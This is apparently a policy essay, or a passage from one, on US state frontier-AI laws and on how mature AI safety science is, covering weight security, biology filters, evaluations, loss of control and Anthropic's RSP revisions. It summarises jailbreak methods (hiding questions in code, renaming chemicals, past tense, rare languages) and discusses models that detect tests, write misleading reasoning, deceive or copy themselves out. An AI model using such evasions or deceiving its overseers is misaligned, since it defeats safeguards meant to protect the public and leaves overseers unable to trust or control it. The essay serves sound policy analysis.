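In 2024 Anthropic objected that the Frontier Model Division would be inexperienced, vaguely directed and open to political pressure, and these objections apply to any agency of this kind. Political pressure can also make an agency too lenient, because an agency that can tighten rules can usually loosen them too. In 2026 the White House opposed even Utah's disclosure bill, so an agency answering to it would probably not have rushed to adopt a new biological test. A statute can guard against this by setting minimum requirements that the agency may raise but not lower, although those minimums then have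 the rigidity that the agency was supposed to avoid.

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for flexible definitions and secure channels for information, but less so for mandatory government testing, which they also list among the capacities to build and which could delay a release. Their case for preparing early doesn't depend on this claim, since an agency can hire and train people long before it requires any tests.

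### Clauses that expire or force a review

Legislators can also set a date for ending or reviewing a law. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends all or part of a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires somebody to report on the law by a set date and leaves it in force meanwhile. Both clauses depend on a date instead of an agreed scientific trigger, so they apply even if nobody can say what would make the science mature. Setting a date addresses part of the critics' complaint that Anthropic's interim step had no end date.

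An ordinary expiry clause has a bad default, however, because the existing duty lapses if the legislature does nothing. Suppose New York's duty to describe thresholds expired on January 1, 2030. The legislature would have to reopen the subject in 2029, and supporters of the new test could ask for it then. But opponents would only need to prevent a vote. If they succeeded, the developer would avoid the new test and would no longer have to describe the quiz.

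A legislature could reverse this by setting an end date for the developer's freedom. The act might let developers choose their own biological tests until January 1, 2030, and then require them to use one that a named standards body has approved, unless the legislature extends the deadline. If the legislature deadlocked, the law would then become stricter, and companies that wanted more time would have to ask for it in public. This works well in the example because the test is nearly two years old by the deadline.

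It would work badly if no good test existed by then. Companies would have to use whatever test the standards body was willing to approve, which might be the quiz. The legislature could add an exception for that case, but companies would then have a reason to revive the argument from immature science and tell the standards body that no test was ever good enough.

Review clauses are safer but weaker, because the law stays the same if legislators ignore the report. A good report gives legislators evidence and a date on which reporters can ask what they plan to do with it.

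### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

All three states chose yearly reports to the legislature, and none put an expiry date on its framework duty. Illinois legislators had an example of an expiry date in their own act, which amends the state's public records law and reprints an exemption for license plate reader data that becomes inoperative on July 1, 2028.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
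|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends updates | Department of Technology | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Yearly reports start | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| What the recommendations cover | Which models and developers the law covers | Any part of the act | Any part of the act |
| Power to make rules | No general power | Rules to implement the act; may consider more reporting and publication duties | No general power |
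| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

Of these proposals, SB 53 has the weakest mechanism for updating its requirements. The Governor of California (2025) promoted the mechanism as responsive, saying that the Department of Technology would recommend updates each year based on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups. But the department reviews the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, not the contents of frameworks, and only the legislature can act on its advice. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a large developer from 2027. Legislators replaced that power with the department's advisory role. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one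 day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The RAISE Act borrows some of its findings almost word for word from the California Report, but it provides stronger powers to update its requirements than SB 53 does. The new office can make rules to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares, so its expertise doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. Each year, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a report that includes any recommended updates to the act.

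These powers mostly concern information. In the 2028 example, the office could probably require developers to publish any results they had from the new test, and it might define how much detail a framework needs. An order to run the test would be harder to defend in court, because the duty being implemented is a duty to describe things. Even if a court upheld the order, an alarming result would not block the model's release, because the act has no minimum safety standard.

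Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. CSIS found that drafts of both those laws had included similar obligations, but legislators removed them. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

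The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* guard fairly carefully against capture, although the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

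The auditor examines compliance with the act's framework section. If the developer's framework promises a quiz and the developer ran it, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer substantially complied. The developer might still have to address the new test under another requirement. In all three states, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates industry-consensus best practices, which would cover the test once most rivals had adopted it. The developer could lawfully answer that it disagreed with the test, though that would be awkward to publish.

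The ban on false or misleading statements might do more, because a developer that knew about the alarming result and still told the public that its model posed little biological risk would have trouble claiming good faith. But the same ban gives a cautious company a reason not to run the test, since the result could contradict its published assessments. None of the three laws clearly removes that incentive by requiring the test.

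That would require changing a statute. The reports due in New York and Illinois in January 2029 could both recommend the test. If legislators agreed at once, they might pass a bill that spring and apply it from 2030, nearly two years after the test appeared. In California, the department's yearly review wouldn't address the question, because it covers only the law's definitions. In the meantime, the developer could legally keep selling the model in all three states unless its own framework prohibited it.

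Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If New York or Illinois alone made a test compulsory, it would therefore probably become routine across the country, unless Congress overrode state law first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes whether Congress should do so as one of the most contested questions in the debate over the draft Great American AI Act.

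## How far the science of testing and safeguards has come

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some parts of AI safety are more mature than others, although Anthropic called the field as a whole nascent in 2024. Engineers know a good deal about protecting a model's weights from theft, but very little about testing whether a model would act against its developer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. The contributors described AI auditing as immature and wrote that risk thresholds still need research. But they also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated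 sexual abuse imagery, they judged the science comparatively mature and considered poor standardization and slow adoption the main obstacles.

Whether a law can go beyond disclosure in a particular area depends mostly on whether that area has an agreed measure, a defensible threshold, and a safeguard with a known effect. An agreed measure tests the thing that matters and gives similar results when different competent people run it. A defensible threshold is a level on that measure at which a duty begins, set for a reason that would hold up in court. A safeguard has a known effect if there is evidence of how much it lowers the risk. A legislature can sometimes manage without all three. It can reasonably require locks on doors without knowing how many burglaries they prevent, because locks are cheap.

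### Security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, remove its remaining safeguards and pass it on to others. The closest thing to an agreed measure of protection against such theft is a scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, summarizes the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five security levels. For each level, it recommends a preliminary benchmark, a set of defenses that should roughly achieve that level.

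*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes the levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 most opportunistic professionals, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, mainly intelligence services. Level 5 is for a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

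That hedge is reasonable. Nobody can test a data center by having a foreign intelligence service attack it, so a Level 5 rating will always depend heavily on expert judgment. At the lower levels, a company can hire people to try to break in and see whether they succeed.

Many of the defenses are familiar from other secure facilities. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for Level 5 with help from security staff at frontier developers. They started from a NIST catalogue of controls that high-security organizations already use. Their draft calls for disconnecting the network that holds the weights from all outside networks, requiring two people to authorize critical operations, and putting two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites.

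One proposed control, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept, has an effect that is easy to calculate. It would slow a thief down even if every other defense had failed. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about six months. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a different way to slow thieves down, with the aim of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

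Level 5 security isn't yet fully achievable. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. They also found that commercial AI chips fall short, partly because manufacturers don't try to defend them against physical attack. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, believes this kind of security isn't currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives engineers a design for Level 5 facilities that run trained models. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still counts protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

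Waiting is also a problem because secure buildings take years to construct and new chips take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to start now so that Level 5 is an option by 2028 or 2029. If a legislature waited for proof that Level 5 was necessary, it could not get Level 5 quickly, however much researchers had learned by then.

The thresholds for deciding which models need which security level are less settled than the defenses themselves. According to Williams and Freund, in February 2026 Anthropic kept its existing security standard as a firm commitment but moved Level 4 into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That standard covers roughly the attackers in the first three levels, plus state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Anthropic for giving a vague estimate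 of how much effort to put into security and not setting a quantitative threshold that its defenses should meet.

A legislature could still set a baseline now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until there is a standard for AI data centers. NIST has begun that work. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe their draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, as groundwork for later guidelines and leave buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI systems, including their weights.

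The European Union has already imposed a more general duty. Its code of practice for the most advanced models requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, as the security association ASIS reports. The appropriate level depends on a specified "Security Goal", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a similar duty for the United States, under which developers would have to run a security program "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and regularly test their own defenses.

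Anthropic's central premise, that the science is immature, is weakest for the security of model weights. A law requiring the largest developers to meet RAND's Level 3 might include a few of the wrong controls, but most of its controls would come from long experience protecting other valuable secrets. RAND had published its security levels a year before Anthropic's 2025 outline, which set no minimum for security.

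### Filters against biological misuse

Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a biology classifier flags a conversation with Claude Fable 5, the system hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a new version of the safeguards that made these handovers about 85% less frequent.

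The company had found in tests that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, so it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The new classifier lets through far more everyday questions about health and education. It still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably harmless.

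The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interferes with ordinary users. Anthropic gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the filter misses, and wrote only that it had verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

Still, the episode counts against the idea that a safeguard has to wait until the science is precise. Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous biology from harmless biology very well, so it blocked nearly all of it. This made the safeguard disruptive, mostly for biologists, but the company could still use it. A legislature could require the same caution, though it probably couldn't relax the rule within weeks, as Anthropic did. That speed is a benefit of the flexibility Anthropic wanted in 2024.

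The most detailed published evidence on how well such filters resist attack is slightly older and comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all Anthropic employees, invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Participants had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Language models wrote the grading criteria and graded the answers.

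The study compared four systems. The previous generation classified questions and answers separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a forbidden question through harmless computer code, or by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The exchange classifier makes this harder by evaluating each answer together with its question. The two-stage version saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production version uses an even cheaper first check based on the protected model's internal activity.

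| System, newest first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version of the filter, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. It flagged 0.05% of requests in a month's trial on real traffic. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs, so the filters have become cheaper to run and less disruptive to users.

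It is harder to say how much safer they have become, because a single vulnerability is very little data. If the production version were as weak as the previous generation, attackers making 198,000 attempts would find about four vulnerabilities on average, but roughly one time in nine they would find one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some rounds. The trend is encouraging, and there is a plausible reason for the new design to work better, but the figure of 0.005 would make a poor legal standard.

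A good result with ordinary participants may not hold against the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Successful attacks often make the model less useful, however. Two of the attack methods reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The researchers are worried by the gap between these results because it suggests that a cleverer attack could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

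These experiments also best support Anthropic's warning that a statute would require the wrong safeguard. If a legislature had copied the best published design into law in early 2025, requiring separate filters for questions and answers, companies would have been forced a year later to run a system that was much more expensive and probably easier to break than the newer design. A law requiring a filter that withstands a set amount of expert attack would have allowed the newer design. The experiments are therefore a much stronger argument against prescribing a filter's design than against requiring that the filter work.

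Writing the second kind of law would still be difficult. There is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, although Anthropic has published an early draft of one. Nobody has established how many hours of attack a filter should withstand, or how far withstanding them reduces the chance of a real biological attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

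A filter also protects only models that the developer runs itself. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, some developers were close to releasing models of similar biological ability with downloadable weights, and such models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse. A developer may also place fewer restrictions on some customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a September release describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

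A law could require developers to put a filter on any hosted model that might give serious help with a biological weapon. It could also require them to hire skilled attackers to test the filter, and to report the hours spent, the number of attempts and every serious failure. Cunningham and colleagues have shown that a company can produce most of those numbers. Legislators would have to leave the passing score unspecified for now.

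### Capability evaluations

A developer finds out which models need a filter or stronger security mainly through tests. Many of these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Their value depends on construct validity, which is how well the score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, one well-known benchmark uses school math word problems to measure multi-step reasoning. If a model could answer by recognizing familiar problems, a high score would be weak evidence of its reasoning ability.

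In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

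Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two models is real.

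The review has limits. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers published academic benchmarks, whereas many of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are private trials by developers, which could be better or worse. It still shows that people who build AI tests often skip basic steps that psychologists have long used for personality tests. A regulator could ask for those steps without waiting for new science.

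Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. Some of it comes from badly designed tests, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer with shortcuts. But even well-designed tests can fail to predict behavior in use. In one study they cite, errors such as unsafe medical advice rose by 10 to 30 percentage points after researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic, while benchmark scores stayed about the same. Tests also can't anticipate every use. Other researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

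Defensible thresholds are also scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk. For biological weapons, the *Singapore Consensus* calls for more studies that measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and for practical thresholds for how much help is too much. The company that interprets the results may also have an incentive to reach a particular conclusion. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its RSP, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Independent review of risk reports may help counter that incentive, but it doesn't establish what the threshold should be.

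A law could specify today how developers test and what they record. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluation reports document the version of the system, the tools it could use, the efforts made to bring out its abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the test to real danger. A law could require these details without agreement on the best test, and they would give outsiders much more to criticize than the summaries that SB 53 requires.

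### Tests that models outgrow

Public benchmarks provide an easy check on Anthropic's claim that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Language models did poorly for about five years on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of about 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. That December, it reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power.

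Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced this set of expert questions from many disciplines in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, working without tools, and later models have scored higher. A test can stay difficult for years, but once models begin to make progress on it, it is fair to say that it becomes outdated within months. Neither benchmark measures danger, but tests of biological or hacking skill probably don't become outdated much more slowly.

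A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer be used to rank them. A saturated benchmark may still be useful in a safety requirement, depending on how the law uses the score.

Suppose a law requires a filter and Level 3 security for any model that beats graduate students on a written virology exam. At first only one model does. Two years later, every frontier model gets nearly full marks, so the exam no longer shows which of them is best at virology. The law still works despite this saturation, because it now requires the filter and the security for all of those models.

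Small models that could never guide anyone through laboratory work might still pass the exam, and their developers would have to pay for protection that nobody needs. The exam also can't identify the models that need more than Level 3. These are good reasons to replace it with a harder or more realistic test, but not to lift the safeguards in the meantime.

Some developers already add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this for new models in 2025 because testing could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The AI company Magic uses ordinary benchmarks as a first screen. If a model scores above a set level, the company must run tests for dangerous capabilities and add protections, or stop development. If every new model scores above that level, the company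 simply has to run the full tests every time.

Saturation does much more harm when a high score is supposed to show that a model is safe. A law might require filters to block 99% of a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Developers would train their filters on the list, and soon every filter would pass. Attackers would meanwhile have moved on to other methods, and filters that no longer stopped them would still meet the legal standard. A test like this needs fresh attacks every time, which is one reason to require testing by skilled human attackers instead of a fixed list.

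A test can also fail to measure the danger from the start, as the written exam did in the 2028 example. This problem of construct validity can affect a new test as easily as an old one.

Anthropic was largely right about how quickly tests become outdated, but its conclusion is too broad. Rapid progress is a strong reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, or at least to let an agency replace them. A legislature could still require safeguards by default and allow a developer to drop them only when a current, validated test shows that they are unnecessary. That rule would give the developer a reason to help improve the tests.

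### Assessment of loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop it. Assessing the risk involves asking whether a model could do this and whether it would. Answering the first question is similar to evaluating other capabilities. The second is about the model's tendencies, which researchers have no good way to measure in situations they haven't tried. Models often identify a scenario as a possible test, and good behavior in those cases is weak evidence of how they will behave in real use.

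Bengio and colleagues found that methods for explaining a model's internal workings still rely on major simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists can't give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

Alignment training tries to make a model act as its developers intend, but Bengio and colleagues report that the safety measures developers add after a model's initial training may not carry over to every kind of input. For example, people can sometimes get past them by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data. In experiments, researchers have also trained models to give false information to complete a task, and the behavior persisted despite safety measures. Models may act differently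 in real use, but these results are good evidence that the effect of training as a safeguard isn't yet known. A company could honestly comply with a law requiring it to train its model against deception without anyone knowing how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Researchers agree on much of what they still need. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for evaluations that work even when a model can detect it is being tested, and for clear red lines that developers could apply in practice. Experts were still asking for both in mid-2026, so legislatures have no finished version of either to adopt.

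*TASTE* is only indirect evidence about regulation, because it concerns choosing between research proposals, not judging whether a model is safe. Still, it suggests that a regulator that asked an AI system to review companies' alignment plans would, for now, get poor advice. A panel of human experts would do better, though even people are estimated to miss the preferred answer nearly a quarter of the time. Developers already use AI systems for much of their internal oversight, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, which lists ways of checking those systems among urgent research problems.

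Thresholds are also unstable. Anthropic's earlier RSP had one for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Applying it requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without the model. A statute that had copied the original two thresholds would now contain rules that Anthropic itself has dropped.

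Containment methods are more advanced than measurement methods. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing, which prevents an AI agent from directly affecting the outside world, as an effective way to limit harm, although it also prevents some useful work. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This catches many problems but isn't reliable, and training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead developers.

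Weight security also helps against a model that tries to copy itself out of the data center. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect most of the defenses against foreign spies to work against it. Their first draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for this danger.

A law could therefore require developers to isolate their most capable models during risky tests, keep records of what the models do, and maintain a way to shut them down, as SB 1047 would have done. These measures don't depend on knowing what a model is inclined to do, but their effect on models much more capable than today's is unknown. Anthropic's premise is correct for tests meant to prove that a model will stay under control, because no legislature could currently write one.

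The table rates each area as of December 2026.

| Area | Agreed measure | Defensible threshold | Safeguard of known effect | What a law could specify today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Mostly: five levels, though the highest are hard to test | Partly: no agreement on which models need which level | Mostly, up to about Level 3 | A minimum level for large developers |
| Filters against biological misuse | No: developers define their own | No | Partly: good results against most attackers, few data on the best | A filter and expert attacks on it, without a pass mark |
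| Capability evaluations | Partly: many tests, often of doubtful validity | No | Not applicable | Which dangers to test for and what to record |
| Assessment of loss of control | No | No | Partly for containment, no for training | Isolation, records and shutdown, but no test of safety |

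## What published frameworks have revealed and changed

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic predicted that published safety frameworks would spread good practice among developers and give lawmakers evidence. We now have enough experience to check both predictions, most of it from Anthropic, which published the first such framework and reports on its own risks in unusual detail. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

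### The promise to pause

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's RSP tied each level of capability to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 came to include classifiers that screen for misuse, access controls, and a security standard for model weights. If a model was about to reach the next level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

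An escape clause in a footnote weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. In the first version of the policy, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the promise depend on what the rest of the industry did. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic could consider lowering its own. It would then also work to persuade the US government to regulate.

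Many readers seem to have missed the clause. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Since Anthropic had published the clause, a law against concealing information would not have helped. People who rely on a fully public framework can still get the wrong idea of what the company has promised.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic released version 3 on February 24, 2026. The table gives the main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them.

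| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| How far ahead the policy sets protections | Two levels beyond current models | One level |
| Security against theft by states (RAND's Level 4) | Part of a future standard that Anthropic never clearly defined | Recommendation to the whole industry |
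| When a model can automate AI research | Make an affirmative case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap |
| Public assessment of overall risk | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger protections became either recommendations to the industry or goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic says it will report whether it meets the goals and that failure would "reflect poorly" on it, but it also says they are not hard commitments.

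In Version 3, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. This could raise standards by spreading good practice, but only if competitors publish enough for Anthropic to see what they are doing.

The largest addition is the risk report. It covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks. Unlike a system card, it also gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains its reasons in a structured way. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing danger, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose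 its directors.

Version 3 requires outside review of a risk report only in rare cases, when the model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, and when Anthropic also considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions hold. Separately, an outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

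### Competition as the reason

Anthropic's main justification was that the overall risk depends on every frontier developer. It argued that if it slowed down to build protections while others did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful companies might take the lead. It also said the old policy created an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

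Little of this is about immature science. Anthropic did call it "overly rigid" to specify protections for distant capability levels, which applies the immature-science argument to its own policy. But its main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that its competitors had not made the same promise. More research into testing would not solve that problem. Neither would a transparency mandate, since it leaves every company free to promise as little as its least careful rival, but a binding rule for all of them might. Williams and Freund drew the same conclusion in March, writing that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and Anthropic did so in June.

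Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause is hard for governments to ignore, but few people will react the same way to a long report in which the company calls the risk too high and carries on. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

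They later became more positive. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would drop under pressure. They also valued the risk reports and the roadmap. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could fairly easily have promised, for example, a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

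Because Anthropic published both versions, outsiders could compare them, see what had been removed, and argue about Anthropic's reasons within weeks. Anthropic still made the change, and the only consequence was apparently a loss of trust. SB 53 would not have made much difference, because a developer can also openly drop a promise from the framework the law requires.

The revisions continued after February. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same report, Anthropic said that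 its models might give people trying to cause harm significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

These facts raise a strong suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models reached it. The phrase "significantly help" was vague, and the company may have had good reasons to want a more precise one. But if a regulator had set the threshold, Anthropic would have had to convince the regulator of those reasons before changing it.

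### What outside readers found

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expected little from the risk reports. He changed his mind after reading the August one, which runs to 186 pages with its companion documents. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it "did not have to disclose".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best public one, that it did not plan to release. The Next Web noted that the company's clearest tests had become saturated and no longer registered gains in capability, which is relevant to legislators deciding whether to rely on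 developers' tests.

SB 53 requires only summaries, and the public doesn't see the ones about internal use. So the risk reports are good evidence that outsiders can learn a great deal from disclosure, but they don't show that a reluctant company would provide the same detail if the law required it to disclose.

Outside reviewers have also found mistakes. METR (2026), the evaluation group that helped with the first RSP, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report in May. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence came from an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would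 probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later tests had persuaded it that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in this way.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research. After the review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An official who checked only whether Anthropic had published its report on time would have missed the problems METR raised.

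### Not yet by a factor of two

METR's objection about partial automation mattered more by the summer. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Version 3 had set its threshold for automated research at that factor, or two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

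METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR saw the private version of the risk report, along with scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

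In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measure, a composite of many benchmarks, gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public statement in August may therefore have been correct, but it was wrong to present as settled a question that the company itself considered open.

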